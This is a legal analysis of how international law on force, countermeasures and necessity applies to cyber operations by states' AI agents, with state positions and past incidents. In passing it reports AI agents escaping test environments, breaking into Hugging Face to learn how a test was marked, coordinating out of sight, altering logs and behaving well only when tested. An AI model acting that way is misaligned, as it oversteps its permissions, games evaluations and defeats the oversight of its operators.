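| France (2019) | Can be an armed attack if it paralyses much of the country | Can be an armed attack if "considerable" |
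| Germany (2021) | Names destruction, injury, death and serious territorial incursions as relevant factors | No specific view |
| Netherlands (2019) | "No international consensus" | Might be a use of force |
| Israel (2020) | Ties force to expected "physical damage, injury, or death"; open to further study | Open to further study |
| Norway (2021) | Severe disabling of critical infrastructure may be an armed attack | May be a use of force |
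| Singapore (2021) | Can be an armed attack in limited circumstances | No specific view |
| African Union (2024) | Case by case, by comparison with conventional violence | No specific view |
| Thailand (2025) | Not an armed attack | Not an armed attack, by the same rule |

Schmitt and Pakkam describe France as the only state that has unambiguously accepted that economic harm alone can amount to an armed attack. But the French document's example is a failure of critical infrastructure that might also "claim numerous victims", so France has not described a purely economic case. Schmitt and Pakkam also wrote in 2024 that no state had ruled out economic harm alone, but Thailand has since done so. They count Germany among the states that accept loss of function as damage, though the German passage on self-defence does not mention loss of function. Germany says that grading an attack is "a political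 decision taken in the framework of international law", which the victim must explain to the Security Council.

Some governments have updated their positions without changing the armed-attack threshold. New Zealand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade, in *New Zealand's updated position statement on The Application of International Law* (2025), said it had revised the parts on collective countermeasures, due diligence and humanitarian law. The new text, *The Application of International Law to State Activities in Cyberspace*, still gives disabling a reactor's cooling as its example of an armed attack. ComplexDiscovery reports that 27 of NATO's 32 members had a national position or shared the EU's common one by early 2026. The other five were Albania, Iceland, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Turkey.

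The dispute over whether loss of function alone can be an armed attack is limited in practice, because a long and severe loss usually causes physical harm. A national blackout lasting weeks in winter would cause the deaths that nearly every government looks for in an armed attack. The disagreement matters most in the first days, when nobody has died yet and ministers want to know whether they may respond with force.

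### How governments have classified past sabotage

No state has publicly treated a cyber operation alone as an armed attack. The French defence ministry observed this in 2019, and it is still true. A state that uses force in self-defence must report it to the Security Council, so a formal claim would normally be recorded in a letter to the Council.

On the facts, Stuxnet is the strongest candidate for an armed attack, since it destroyed roughly a ninth of the centrifuges at Natanz. Some of the Tallinn experts thought that it had reached the threshold. An opinion article in The National (2026) ranks it highest, alongside the Ukrainian blackout of 2015. Iran did not claim that it was an armed attack. In November 2010 President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted only that software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges. Iran had reasons to play down the damage to a prized programme,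 so we can infer little from its restraint about its view of the law.

The Ukrainian blackouts are weaker examples of an armed attack than the article suggests. In December 2015 hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three regional companies, and crews restored it within about six hours, largely by hand. A year later an attack on a substation near Kyiv cut about a fifth of the capital's electricity consumption for just over an hour. Analysts later concluded that the hackers behind the second attack had probably tried to cause lasting damage and failed. France's position excludes attacks whose effects are limited or reversible, as they were in both blackouts. Ukraine blamed Russia, which had already seized Crimea by force, so calling the blackouts armed attacks would have added little to its case.

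The 2017 NotPetya malware tests the argument that economic harm can amount to an armed attack. The White House put its worldwide cost at about $10 billion. The Danish shipping company Maersk lost up to $300 million, and the French building-materials group Saint-Gobain lost about a quarter of a billion euros in sales. In February 2018 the White House called it the "most destructive and costly cyber-attack in history" and promised international consequences, which were sanctions. France knew about these losses when it wrote in 2019 that considerable economic damage could amount to an armed attack, but the same document said that no state had yet classified a cyberattack against itself as one. Either $10 billion spread over many countries was too little to qualify, or the victims did not want to make the claim.

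About an hour before Russia's full invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, an attack on Viasat's satellite network disabled tens of thousands of modems, many of which the company had to replace. German operators lost remote contact with about 5,800 wind turbines, though the turbines kept generating power. The EU called the attack unacceptable and irresponsible. Ukraine was already exercising self-defence against the invasion, so it did not need to make a separate claim over the satellite attack. The spillover in Germany was far too slight to support a German claim of self-defence.

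Albania came closest to openly discussing self-defence. In July 2022 Iranian state hackers attacked the government's systems, and Albania had to take most of its online public services offline for a time. Microsoft's investigators judged that the destructive attempt affected less than a tenth of the systems they examined. Prime Minister Edi Rama called the attack state aggression, cut diplomatic relations with Iran and gave its embassy staff 24 hours to leave. He considered asking NATO to invoke Article 5, the alliance's collective defence clause, but decided against it. NATO condemned the attack and the United States imposed sanctions on Iran's intelligence ministry, but neither called it an armed attack.

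On 29 December 2025 attackers struck at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a heat and power plant that serves almost half a million people. They damaged control equipment and cut the farms' links to the grid operator, but the farms kept producing electricity and the heating stayed on. Poland's digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, spoke of Russian sabotage and said the country had come very close to a blackout. The national computer emergency team compared the attacks to arson, which conveys that the attackers wanted to destroy things but falls well short of describing an act of war.

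Allied governments responded together in July 2026 after accusing Russia of a campaign against at least ten European countries. They summoned Russian ambassadors, and France announced sanctions on nine people and four organisations. According to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Nato fordømmer russiske dataangrep*, the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said that Russia's FSB security service had coordinated the campaign and that its aims included sabotage of railways, as in Poland. NATO's *Statement of condemnation by the North Atlantic Council* (2026) described the campaign as a threat to allied security. By September allies were discussing Article 5 over sabotage, cyberattacks and Russian strikes but had not reached a consensus, according to the Ukrainian news agency УНН's *В НАТО заговорили о статье 5 из-за российских гибридных атак* (2026).

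The wars of 2026 included larger cyber operations, but always alongside bombs or troops, so nobody needed to ask whether the cyber operations would have been armed attacks by themselves. After the American raid on Caracas in January, President Donald Trump said the city had lost power "due to a certain expertise that we have". CSIS's *How Will Cyber Warfare Shape the U.S.-Israel Conflict with Iran?* calls this public claim of credit unprecedented. Trump's remark did not explain how American forces had cut the power, and Venezuela denounced the whole raid as military aggression. In the first hours of the American and Israeli attack on Iran, Iranian internet traffic fell below 4% of its normal level, according to the Turkish research institute SETA (2026). Iran's government has often cut the internet itself, so the attackers may not have caused the whole drop.

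These cyber operations suggest that governments do not treat a blackout of a few hours, or even billions in commercial losses, as an armed attack. But none has a confirmed death toll of its own, so they do not show how governments would treat an operation that killed many people. A government's silence also does not always reflect a legal opinion, since attribution took months in several cases and a victim may not want a war.

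### Adding small incidents together

An operation by AI agents may consist of many acts that each do little damage. Suppose that over a month agents shut down 40 pumping stations in 40 small towns, each for one afternoon. No single outage is serious enough to be an armed attack. Lawyers have long argued about whether a state may add such incidents together to reach the threshold, a theory known as accumulation of events or the pin-prick theory.

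The Tallinn experts accepted that several incidents could together amount to an armed attack. They required convincing evidence that the same originator, or several acting in concert, had carried out the incidents, that the incidents were related, and that together they reached the required scale and effects. France and Singapore have published nearly the same conditions. At their 2023 Vilnius summit, NATO's leaders declared that a "cumulative set of malicious cyber activities" could amount to an armed attack.

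The International Court of Justice has never decided a case on the theory that smaller incidents can add up to an armed attack, but it has left the possibility open. In *Nicaragua*, the Court had too little information about cross-border incursions into Honduras and Costa Rica to say whether they were an armed attack "singly or collectively". In *Oil Platforms*, it found that the incidents the United States relied on did not amount to an armed attack, even cumulatively. In 2005, in a case between the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, it held that even if a series of rebel raids could be regarded as cumulative, the raids were not attributable to the Congo.

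Supporters argue that without accumulation an attacker could divide a large attack into small pieces and escape the consequences. Opponents reply that a government could save up old grievances and strike when it suits, which is closer to revenge than to defence. In 1964 British aircraft bombed a fort at Harib in Yemen after a series of raids into the neighbouring British-protected South Arabian Federation. Britain pleaded self-defence, but the Security Council condemned reprisals and deplored the British action. In the American case for the 2026 war with Iran, such reasoning can cover decades. The Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* includes a defence of the war that cites Iranian aggression over that length of time, though it also argues that the two countries were already in an armed conflict.

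The conditions are easily met when one state launches all the agents with one goal. If a military unit tells 40 agents to disrupt 40 towns, the incidents have one author and one purpose, so it is more natural to call them a single operation with 40 parts. Dividing the work among agents gives the attacker no legal advantage if the victim can prove who launched them.

Attacks by separate groups are not a single campaign just because the groups used the same AI model. If 40 unconnected gangs download the same model and each uses it to extort money from a town, the attacks may look identical because the same model planned them. As agents make different attackers' methods look alike, investigators will more often mistake unrelated attacks for a campaign. An injured government could then count these crimes together and wrongly accuse a state of an armed attack.

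It is unclear whether operators are acting in concert when only their agents coordinate. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had planned together on their own message board, but they all had one operator, so a lawyer could still trace the attack to a single source. If agents belonging to several states and companies met on such a board and disrupted the same grid, they would have acted together without any common plan among their operators. If an agent is legally only a tool, the operators themselves must act in concert, and these would not have done so. A victim might still argue that any operator who learned of the coordination and let its agents carry on had joined in, but neither the experts nor the states that accept accumulation have addressed this.

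The requirement that incidents be related is also harder to meet when agents choose their own steps. One agent may stop a pump to extort money, another by mistake while mapping a network, and a third because its operator's rival owns the utility. The incidents involve the same type of target and happen in the same month, but they have no common purpose. French doctrine requires the attacks to be coordinated, and an adviser could not show coordination from similar damage and dates.

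An injured government should therefore count only the incidents it can link to the same actor, and then ask whether those alone are grave enough to be an armed attack. The American water intrusions of 2026 might meet the conditions for being counted together, because they had similar targets and the same Iranian actors were allegedly behind them. But their combined effects were lost water pressure in some towns and precautionary notices to boil water, with no reported deaths or wrecked plants. That would justify a strong protest, and countermeasures if Iran was responsible, but it would fall well short of an armed attack.

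## What changes when nobody intended the damage

Suppose the neighbouring government now admits that one of its military units launched the agent that burst the mains, but says the unit had told the agent only to map the waterworks' network. Suppose also that several patients died when the hospital closed, so the harm is grave enough for an armed attack. The injured state's advisers must decide whether damage nobody ordered can be an armed attack, and whether the neighbour has an excuse.

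The lack of intent changes little for wrongs short of an armed attack, because intention matters only where the broken rule requires it. Haataja finds no such requirement in the ban on the use of force or in the rule on sovereignty. He concludes that if Stuxnet had caused the same damage in the countries it spread to by accident, that would have been a use of force against them too.

Intervention is the exception, because it requires coercion, and coercion requires a purpose. If a fault makes an agent cut a region's power every evening, its operator has not intervened. But Haataja looks at the state's purpose in using the software, not at each technical effect. A state that deploys an agent to force another state to change its policy still intervenes if the agent shuts down a different substation from the one planned.

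### Whether an armed attack must be intended

Article 51 of the Charter does not mention intention. The English text uses "armed attack" and the equally authentic French text uses "agression armée", and neither phrase seems to describe an accident. Lawyers who think the attacker must have intended the harm also rely on two judgments.

In *Oil Platforms*, the International Court of Justice (2003) considered a series of incidents that the United States blamed on Iran. It reasoned that a missile fired from more than 100 kilometres away could not have been aimed at a particular tanker, only programmed to hit something in Kuwaiti waters. It also found no proof that anyone had laid the mine that damaged the *Bridgeton*, an American-flagged ship, "with the specific intention of harming that ship, or other United States vessels". Even together, these incidents did not seem to the Court to be an armed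 attack on the United States. Read literally, this means that a state commits an armed attack only if it intends to harm the particular victim.

The Court's phrase about specific intention is better read as part of asking whether the United States was the target at all, since Iran and Iraq were both laying mines in waters that ships of many countries used. The Court did not repeat the phrase when it considered the *Samuel B. Roberts*, an American warship that hit a mine in 1988, although that mine could also have hit any ship. It accepted that the mining of a single warship might justify self-defence, and the American claim failed largely for lack of proof. The literal reading would also lead to the absurd result that a state could release an agent to disable any water utility it happened to reach without having attacked anyone.

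The other judgment is *Nicaragua*, in which the International Court of Justice (1986) said it had difficulty classifying the incursions into Honduras and Costa Rica partly because it knew too little about "their possible motivations". The remark makes sense for small border incidents, since a patrol that has lost its way differs from one with orders to burn a village, even if both end up exchanging fire. But the Court made the remark in passing and did not explain how much weight motives carry, so it provides little support for a rule about an operation that kills people in a hospital.

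The 2013 Tallinn Manual, edited by Schmitt, discusses a case in which one state spies on another's networks and unexpectedly does significant damage to its infrastructure. Most of the experts involved thought that only scale and effects mattered, not intention. Some would not call this an armed attack, but accepted that the victim could still act against the effects, especially under the plea of necessity, a narrow excuse for breaking an obligation in order to avert a grave and imminent peril.

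The majority then considerably narrowed the victim's right to self-defence. Force must be necessary, and the experts expected this to be a significant hurdle after an accident. If the neighbour's unit has shut the agent down and apologised, bombing the unit's headquarters protects nobody. The argument for force is much stronger if the agent is still moving from one city's pumps to the next and its operators cannot or will not stop it, whatever they originally intended.

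Marques thinks that AI will push the law further towards the majority's position. What a machine-learning system does depends on its training, its inputs and the networks it encounters, and often not even its developers can explain it afterwards. A test of intention would therefore depend on information that may not exist. He would instead ask what harm the operation caused, how directly it caused it, and whether the state could reasonably have foreseen the harm when it deployed the system. Under his test, a state that skips testing or supervision would be responsible for the predictable results. It would usually be responsible for hijacking as well, because security researchers have documented the common ways of manipulating such systems. Only a highly sophisticated or unprecedented manipulation might break the causal link between the state's conduct and the harm.

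The law of armed conflict, which has a separate concept of "attack", already contains a test based on foresight rather than purpose. Canada's 2022 statement, which appears in CCDCOE's *Attack (international humanitarian law)*, counts a cyber activity as an attack if its effects are "reasonably expected" to injure people or damage objects.

There is a good case against Marques, who cites *Nicaragua* for the view that armed attacks do not depend on intentions. The passage he relies on concerns scale and effects, and the remark about motivations comes later in the same judgment. More importantly, investigators can find out what an agent was told to do by the unit operating it without knowing why the agent opened a valve, because orders, contracts and the instructions typed into the agent are ordinary evidence. After the Hugging Face break-in, investigators struggled to work out what the agents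 were trying to do, but OpenAI knew what tasks it had set.

Foreseeability is also less objective than it looks, because it depends on how one describes the event. Hardly anyone would have predicted that agents taking a test would attack another company to learn how the test was marked, but it was easy to predict that an agent with hacking skills might leave its test environment. Almost nothing an agent does is foreseeable if described that narrowly, while the broader description makes almost everything foreseeable, which amounts to strict liability, meaning responsibility regardless of fault. Marques does not say which description a court should use.

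His argument is also mostly about responsibility, which does not necessarily give the injured state a right to use force. A state can owe reparation and face countermeasures for damage it never intended. Article 51 exists so that states can protect themselves from violence, and a defender of the minority view can argue that an accident that is already over poses no such danger.

The majority view still seems better, because a victim seldom knows the attacker's intention in time. If it had to prove hostile intent before defending itself, any attacker could block its response by denying intent. This problem has little to do with opacity. The requirement of necessity already rules out force against an accident that has ended, and the victim can judge whether it has ended from what is happening in its own pumping stations. Intention is still useful evidence, since a state that meant to do damage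 is more likely to try again.

### How governments have treated unintended force

No government has had to respond in public to accidental damage by another state's AI agent. The nearest precedents involve missiles.

On 3 July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an Iranian fighter and shot it down over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The United States claimed self-defence, saying the captain had believed an attack on his ship was imminent. *The Downing of Flight PS752* (RMLNLU Law Review, 2021) recounts that the Pentagon's inquiry concluded the crew had made an honest and reasonable mistake and had not been negligent. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, also investigated but took no position on whether the mistake was honest or reasonable.

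Iran did not accept that the US downing of Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 was an accident. It called the shooting a deliberate crime and took the United States to the International Court of Justice in 1989, but did not claim a right to strike back in self-defence. The two governments settled in 1996, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting legal liability. Several other governments, including Britain, France, Germany and Japan, seemed in 1988 to accept that a mistake of fact might excuse the shooting.

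The Indian case involved no belief in an attack. On 9 March 2022 an Indian supersonic cruise missile came down near Mian Channu, about 124 kilometres inside Pakistan. It carried no warhead and killed nobody. Pakistan's military announced the incident the next day. On 11 March India said it had fired the missile accidentally because of a technical malfunction during routine maintenance, called the incident deeply regrettable and ordered an inquiry. Pakistan summoned India's senior diplomat, protested the violation of its airspace and demanded a joint investigation, which India did not grant. Prime Minister Imran Khan said that Pakistan could have responded but had shown restraint. That August India dismissed three air force officers for departing from standard procedures.

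On 15 November 2022, during a heavy Russian bombardment of Ukraine, a missile killed two men at a grain facility in Przewodów, a Polish village near the Ukrainian border. President Volodymyr Zelensky blamed Russia and called the strike an attack on collective security. Russia denied responsibility and accused Polish officials of provocation. Poland summoned the Russian ambassador, raised the readiness of some military units and considered requesting consultations under Article 4 of NATO's treaty. By the next day, President Andrzej Duda and NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, said that the missile was probably a stray Ukrainian air defence missile and that they saw no sign of an intentional attack. Stoltenberg held Russia ultimately responsible because Ukraine had been defending itself against the bombardment. Poland did not request the consultations. Zelensky at first insisted that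 the missile was not Ukrainian, and Ukraine did not accept Poland's later finding that it was.

In all three cases the injured state responded with protests, litigation or consultations rather than force. In the two 2022 cases it also quickly treated the event as something other than an attack, which gives some support to the minority of the Tallinn experts. But the Indian missile did too little harm to be a clear armed attack even if India had fired it deliberately, and Poland did not want to treat Ukraine as an enemy. The requirement that force be necessary explains the restraint just as well, since there was nothing left to repel. None of the governments announced a legal rule that accidents cannot be armed attacks.

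These cases are also an imperfect guide to how governments would react to an agent, because they involved so much physical evidence. Pakistan had tracked the missile from its launch, and Polish investigators had fragments and a crater. An agent may leave only logs, which its operator holds and the agent may have altered. A missile strike is also over once the missile lands, whereas a government that has just found an agent in one waterworks cannot know whether copies are running in others. It may therefore be slower than Pakistan and Poland were to accept that the damage was accidental.

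The Court has given little guidance. Papp (2016) found that the Court had never decided the merits of a case about force against an aircraft, although Regojo Montero traces mistaken attacks on aircraft back to at least 1955, when Bulgaria shot down an Israeli airliner.

### A mistaken attack and a mistaken defence

The captain of the *Vincennes* meant to fire but was wrong about his target, while the Indian crew did not mean to launch anything. Lawyers treat these cases differently because a state acting in self-defence may argue that it reasonably thought the facts gave it the right to use force. The neighbour's military unit cannot argue this, because it was not defending anyone when it sent an agent into a foreign waterworks. It may have had less reason to expect the damage, but an honest mistake about how fragile the pumps were does not justify causing it.

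Mistaken defence becomes relevant if the software was guarding something. Suppose a state puts an agent in charge of protecting its grid and authorises it to disable any computer that attacks. A criminal gang attacks through servers it has hijacked at a foreign water company, and the agent shuts them down, along with the company's pumps. Haataja warns that a system responding automatically like this would have to make complex factual and legal assessments by itself.

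Lawyers disagree on whether even a reasonable mistake is enough. On the strict view, Article 51 applies "if an armed attack occurs", so a state that fires when no attack has occurred or is about to occur has broken the ban on force, however careful it was. The Court gave this view some support in *Oil Platforms*, where the United States asked for some discretion in judging what its security required and the Court answered that the requirement of necessity in self-defence is "strict and objective". Older support comes from 1904, when a Russian fleet on its way to fight Japan fired on British fishing boats in the North Sea, mistaking them for torpedo boats. An international commission of inquiry found no torpedo boats and held the firing unjustified, and Russia paid compensation. RMLNLU Law Review counts this as absolute liability.

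The same article proposes strict liability for cases like Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752. Iranian forces, expecting an American strike, shot the plane down near Tehran in January 2020, killing 176 people. BESA Center's *International Law and the Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* finds Iran at fault without relying on strict liability. It argues that Iran failed to take the reasonable precaution of closing its airspace that day and made matters worse by at first presenting the crash as a technical failure.

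On the other view, an honest and objectively reasonable mistake excuses the force. The Tallinn experts' standard of reasonableness supports this, and the governments that sympathised with Washington in 1988 seemed to agree. Marko Milanovic tentatively accepts such an excuse only for on-the-spot reactions that leave no time to deliberate. That limit is sensible because a sailor with minutes to decide deserves some allowance for error, while a government that spent months building an automated defence had time to consider what might go wrong.

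### Deeks's three scenarios

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and former lawyer for the US National Security Council, has examined what would count as a reasonable mistake when software decides to fire. She found almost no earlier writing on the question and calls her conclusions tentative. She starts from the standard she thinks states are most likely to accept, which requires a state to act in good faith and in an objectively reasonable way. Her three scenarios all involve armed underwater drones that defend a coast without further orders.

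In the flawed-system scenario, two foreign warships pass lawfully through the coastal state's waters, and its drones mistake this for an imminent attack and sink them. Under strict liability, the coastal state has plainly broken the ban on the use of force. Under the reasonableness standard, it may not have if it trained the drones on good data, tested them in realistic conditions and built them to use only necessary and proportionate force, though it may still have to pay for the ships. Deeks adds that a reasonable state would switch the drones off after such an error and test them again.

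In the poisoned-system scenario, a saboteur state corrupts the drones' training data or hacks them later, and they fire on a third country's cruise ship and naval centre. If the corruption came before the owner's final tests, and reasonable security or testing would have caught it, the owner is probably responsible for the attack. If it came afterwards, the owner has a better defence, provided its protection against hacking was reasonable. The saboteur's position is also weaker if it could foresee that the drones would fire. The third country may want to strike the owner at once, so Deeks advises the owner to contact that country immediately and perhaps give it forensic evidence. If the third country believes the explanation, it should conclude that force is unnecessary.

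In Deeks's last scenario, two competing systems both work as their designers intended. One state's drones approach another's and use sonar to study them. The second state's drones jam the sonar, the first state's drones treat the jamming as hostile and fire warning shots, and the second state's drones respond with missiles. Deeks concludes that the two states probably could not plead an unforeseeable event. Such an encounter might have been rare enough for that plea in 2015, but so many states now use these drones that both should have expected it.

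The same thing could happen between agents guarding two national grids. If each has orders to disable the source of any traffic it judges hostile, a harmless probe by one could leave both countries without power, even though neither government had decided to attack. That is a reason to keep automatic responses inside a state's own network.

Before states deploy a system that can start a fight, Deeks would require very high confidence in its performance, attempts by friendly hackers to break into it, and trials against an adversarial system, as well as ordinary testing. She prefers to treat these checks as part of what reasonableness already demands. If states think reasonableness does not demand that much, she proposes that they adopt a higher standard, "abundance of caution", borrowed from rules on uncertain hazards in other fields. She thinks the mistakes in her three scenarios would very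 likely not have happened under either standard.

Her checks apply fairly well to agents that defend power and water systems, with one complication. A drone fires at a ship it can detect, even if it misidentifies the ship, but a cyber agent often finds only the last computer in a chain. The Hugging Face intrusion, for example, ran through accounts and services whose owners had done nothing wrong. A government that lets an agent strike back at whatever machine the traffic came from knows that the machine may belong to another victim, so it would struggle to call hitting that victim a reasonable mistake, even with excellent test results. Testing can also mislead, because an agent that can tell a test from real use may behave well only in the test.

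### Why force majeure will rarely help

The neighbour might argue instead that the agent was beyond its control. Article 23 of the Articles on State Responsibility recognises force majeure, which excuses a breach when an irresistible force or an unforeseen event, beyond the state's control, makes it materially impossible to meet an obligation. The excuse does not apply when compliance has only become difficult. The Commission's commentary mentions aircraft that enter foreign airspace because of a storm or a loss of control.

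The neighbour's agent hardly fits the force majeure excuse in Article 23. Nothing made it impossible for the unit to stay out of the waterworks. The unit also launched the agent, and Article 23 excludes situations that are due to the state's own conduct, "either alone or in combination with other factors". Under the commentary, a state that contributed unwittingly and in good faith, by doing something it would do differently in hindsight, keeps the excuse if the event was still unforeseen. That was easier to argue before 2026. Agents have since publicly broken out of tests and entered systems that nobody had directed them to, so a government can no longer call it unforeseen when an agent exceeds its instructions.

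The article also denies the excuse to a state that "has assumed the risk" of the situation, because a state that agrees to bear a danger cannot pass the loss to someone else when the danger materialises. If the neighbour had promised other governments that it would answer for whatever its agents did, it could not later plead that one had gone out of control. The commentary requires the acceptance to be unequivocal and directed towards the states to which the obligation is owed. A private memorandum in which a general accepts the risk of deviation would therefore probably not meet this condition, but it would still defeat the plea because it would prove that the general had foreseen the event.

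The case for force majeure is strongest when someone uses a method nobody had seen before to hijack an agent that its owner had protected well. Some lawyers would reject the excuse even then, arguing that anyone who deploys autonomous systems should expect interference. If the damage amounts to force, Article 26 may also bar the plea, because it allows no such excuse for breaching a peremptory norm, one from which states may never depart. The ban on aggression is such a norm, and many lawyers say the whole ban on force is too. Even if the plea succeeds, Article 27 leaves open whether the state must compensate the victim for its losses.

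### Who should have to prove the mistake

Deeks would make the state that deployed the system prove that its error was honest and reasonable. This fits the International Court of Justice's usual rule on the burden of proof. It is also practical, because the deploying state has the orders, the test results and the records of what its staff knew, while the victim has little evidence beyond the damaged plant.

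If an armed attack required intention, an injured state claiming self-defence would have to prove what the neighbour's officers had wanted, mostly from documents in the neighbour's possession. A government could then benefit from keeping poor records. Excusing accidents too easily would also weaken deterrence.

If the deploying state bears the burden, the records that would clear it may also expose its intelligence methods, so an innocent government may choose to remain under suspicion rather than release them. It could instead show them in confidence to a third state or an outside investigator that both sides trust. METR's study of the OpenAI agents is a rough model for this, despite its limits.

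The injured state's advisers should therefore ask the neighbour what instructions the unit gave the agent, what tests it ran beforehand, what warnings it received, and when it tried to stop the agent. The timing of that attempt may be the most telling, because an operator who did not want the damage would normally have tried to stop the agent as soon as it learned of the burst mains, and would have warned the waterworks.

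## Choosing a response that the law allows

While the neighbouring government looks for its records, the agent may still be operating, and the injured state has to choose a response. From least to most drastic, it can ask for help, take lawful but unfriendly steps, take countermeasures, plead necessity or use force in self-defence. A more drastic option does not always require more evidence. For example, a government must identify a responsible state before it takes countermeasures, but it can plead necessity against an unknown attacker.

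### A request for help or shutdown

Any government can ask for help without accusing anyone. When it asks foreign governments and companies to preserve their logs, it can also ask them to stop the agent. A UN group of government experts recommended in 2015 that states respond to such requests when critical infrastructure is under attack, though the recommendation is voluntary. If the neighbour consents, the injured state's own technicians may disable the servers, within the limits of that consent.

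An early request also helps if the state turns to harsher options. It gives the neighbour the knowledge that the duty of due diligence depends on, and it can serve as the demand a state must make before taking countermeasures. A government that later claims self-defence will also want to show that it asked first.

A request works only if the recipient can carry it out. If the operator uses a model through a company's service, the company can suspend the account, which cuts the agent off from its model wherever the agent is running. If the operator downloaded the model, no company can cut it off this way, and copies may be running in countries that have received no request. A hosting company that is trying to help can also delete the rented machine, and with it the only record of the agent's orders. The request should therefore ask the company to disconnect the machine and copy it before wiping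 anything.

### Retorsion

Retorsion consists of acts that are unfriendly but break no legal obligation. Stroppa, in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and unilateral measures of self-help against malicious cyber operations*, a study for CCDCOE, finds it the most flexible remedy. The injured state need not show that anyone broke the law or that a state was behind the operation, and no rule of proportionality applies. After the hacking of the Democratic National Committee in 2016, for instance, the United States expelled 35 Russian diplomats and imposed sanctions.

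Expelling diplomats puts pressure on a government, so it does little about an agent whose operator has lost control. It may also close the channel the two governments would have used to exchange logs. Technical acts of retorsion are more useful in the first hours. The injured state may block traffic from the neighbour's networks at its own border, slow the intruder down, or lure it into a decoy system and watch what it does. These steps work the same way whoever launched the agent.

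The main danger is that an act meant as retorsion turns out to be illegal. If a trade treaty forbids an embargo, the embargo needs another justification. Most scholars think that spying in peacetime is lawful, and on that view the injured state may search the attacker's computers. But Stroppa warns that if the search damages data or systems, it will probably breach the other state's sovereignty. A government that uses its own AI agent for the search takes this risk, because the agent may cause such damage.

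### Countermeasures

If the evidence points to the neighbour's military unit and the neighbour refuses to shut the agent down, the injured state may take countermeasures, such as disrupting the unit's servers, until the neighbour stops its wrongful act and repairs the damage. The measures must be temporary and, as far as possible, reversible.

A countermeasure must be commensurate with the injury, taking into account the gravity of the wrong and the rights at stake, but it need not be the same kind of act. In 1978 France refused to let a Pan Am flight unload in Paris because the airline had switched passengers to a smaller aircraft in London. The United States responded by ordering a ban on some Air France flights to Los Angeles. An arbitral tribunal accepted the American measure as not clearly disproportionate, and said that such judgements could at best be approximate.

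Countermeasures must be proportionate. After Hungary abandoned a joint dam project on the Danube, Czechoslovakia diverted most of the river's water to a power plant on its own territory. In 1997 the International Court of Justice held that this was not a lawful countermeasure, because depriving Hungary of its fair share of a shared river was disproportionate. That ruling would count against a government that responded to the loss of a city's water by cutting off a neighbour's, as would the rule that countermeasures may not affect obligations protecting fundamental human rights.

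Margulies (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold*, argues that the victim should have some leeway in judging proportionality, because an unduly strict reading rewards whoever strikes first. In exchange, the victim would have to take feasible precautions, such as studying the target network beforehand, having a separate system monitor the responding agent and helping to repair unintended damage. He presents this as the direction in which the law is moving, so an adviser cannot yet promise a government that the leeway exists.

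Countermeasures may not involve force. This rule matters most for damage like the burst mains, which is clearly a use of force but may fall short of an armed attack. In a separate opinion in the *Oil Platforms* case, Judge Bruno Simma argued that the victim of such an act may use limited, proportionate force in defence. A minority of the Tallinn experts also supported forcible countermeasures, but the Articles on State Responsibility and the Court's judgments exclude them. The injured state may therefore disable the unit's servers for a week but not wreck a turbine in return.

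#### Notice

Before taking countermeasures, the injured state must call on the responsible state to stop. It must also announce the countermeasures and offer to negotiate, but it may skip the announcement when it needs to act urgently to protect its rights. Canada, Israel, Norway, Britain and the United States have addressed the need for speed in cyberspace, where an attacker with a day's warning can move to other servers. Stroppa thinks the injured state must first call on the responsible state to stop even in urgent cases, though she notes that some scholars doubt that customary law requires this.

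Notifying the responsible government is more useful when an agent has overstepped its orders, because that government may not know what its agent is doing. OpenAI's staff took four days to link their own agents to a break-in that had been in the news. Telling the neighbour that its unit's agent is inside a foreign waterworks could get the agent shut down within an hour, which a week of disrupting servers would not. If the neighbour then shuts the agent down, the injured state may still use countermeasures to obtain compensation, but not to punish.

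#### Help from allies

A country with a small cyber agency may want an ally to take countermeasures for it. In the *Nicaragua* case, the International Court of Justice held that wrongs done to El Salvador, Honduras and Costa Rica could not justify countermeasures by the United States, a third state. In 2001 the International Law Commission left open whether third states may take countermeasures. In 2019 Estonia's president, Kersti Kaljulaid, said that states not directly injured may take them to help one that is. France rejected this in the same year, and Canada said in 2022 that it had not seen enough state practice to support it.

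Estonia argues that a right only strong cyber powers can exercise gives small states little protection. Opponents argue that a coalition could multiply the harm to a wrongly accused state. Blaming the wrong attacker is more likely when agents make different attackers' methods look alike, which somewhat strengthens the opponents' case. Allies may still share intelligence, lend engineers and take their own measures of retorsion without settling the dispute.

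#### The wrong state

An injured state that takes a countermeasure against an innocent state breaches international law. It would then owe reparation, and the innocent state could take countermeasures against it. The same applies if a countermeasure against the responsible state also disables a hospital in another country, because the responsible state's wrongdoing only excuses measures against that state. A hijacked agent makes both mistakes easier, since the commands really did come from its owner's servers.

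If a private group ran the agent, the injured state can respond only to the host state's own wrongdoing, such as leaving the servers running after it received precise notice. The countermeasure must match that failure, which is usually smaller than the sabotage. Governments that do not accept due diligence as a legal duty in cyberspace will consider even that countermeasure unlawful.

### The plea of necessity

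Suppose instead that nobody knows who launched the agent, that it is moving on to the next city's pumps, and that its commands come through a server in a third country whose government has not replied. Countermeasures are unavailable because no responsible state has been identified. Necessity, under Article 25 of the Articles on State Responsibility, fits better because it depends on the danger, not on anyone's wrongdoing. The Tallinn experts agreed that a state may invoke it without knowing who launched the operation. Stroppa lists France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland among the states whose published positions on cyberspace include necessity.

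A state can plead necessity only if a grave and imminent peril threatens an essential interest and the state has no way to protect that interest other than the act in question. The act must not seriously impair an essential interest of the state to which the obligation is owed, or of the international community as a whole. The plea also fails if the state contributed to the situation, or if the obligation itself rules out such an excuse. Hungary relied on the plea in the Danube case, partly because it feared for Budapest's drinking water. The International Court of Justice accepted that the plea exists in customary law but rejected Hungary's claim. It found that the danger was uncertain and not imminent, that Hungary had other means of dealing with it, and that Hungary had helped bring the situation about.

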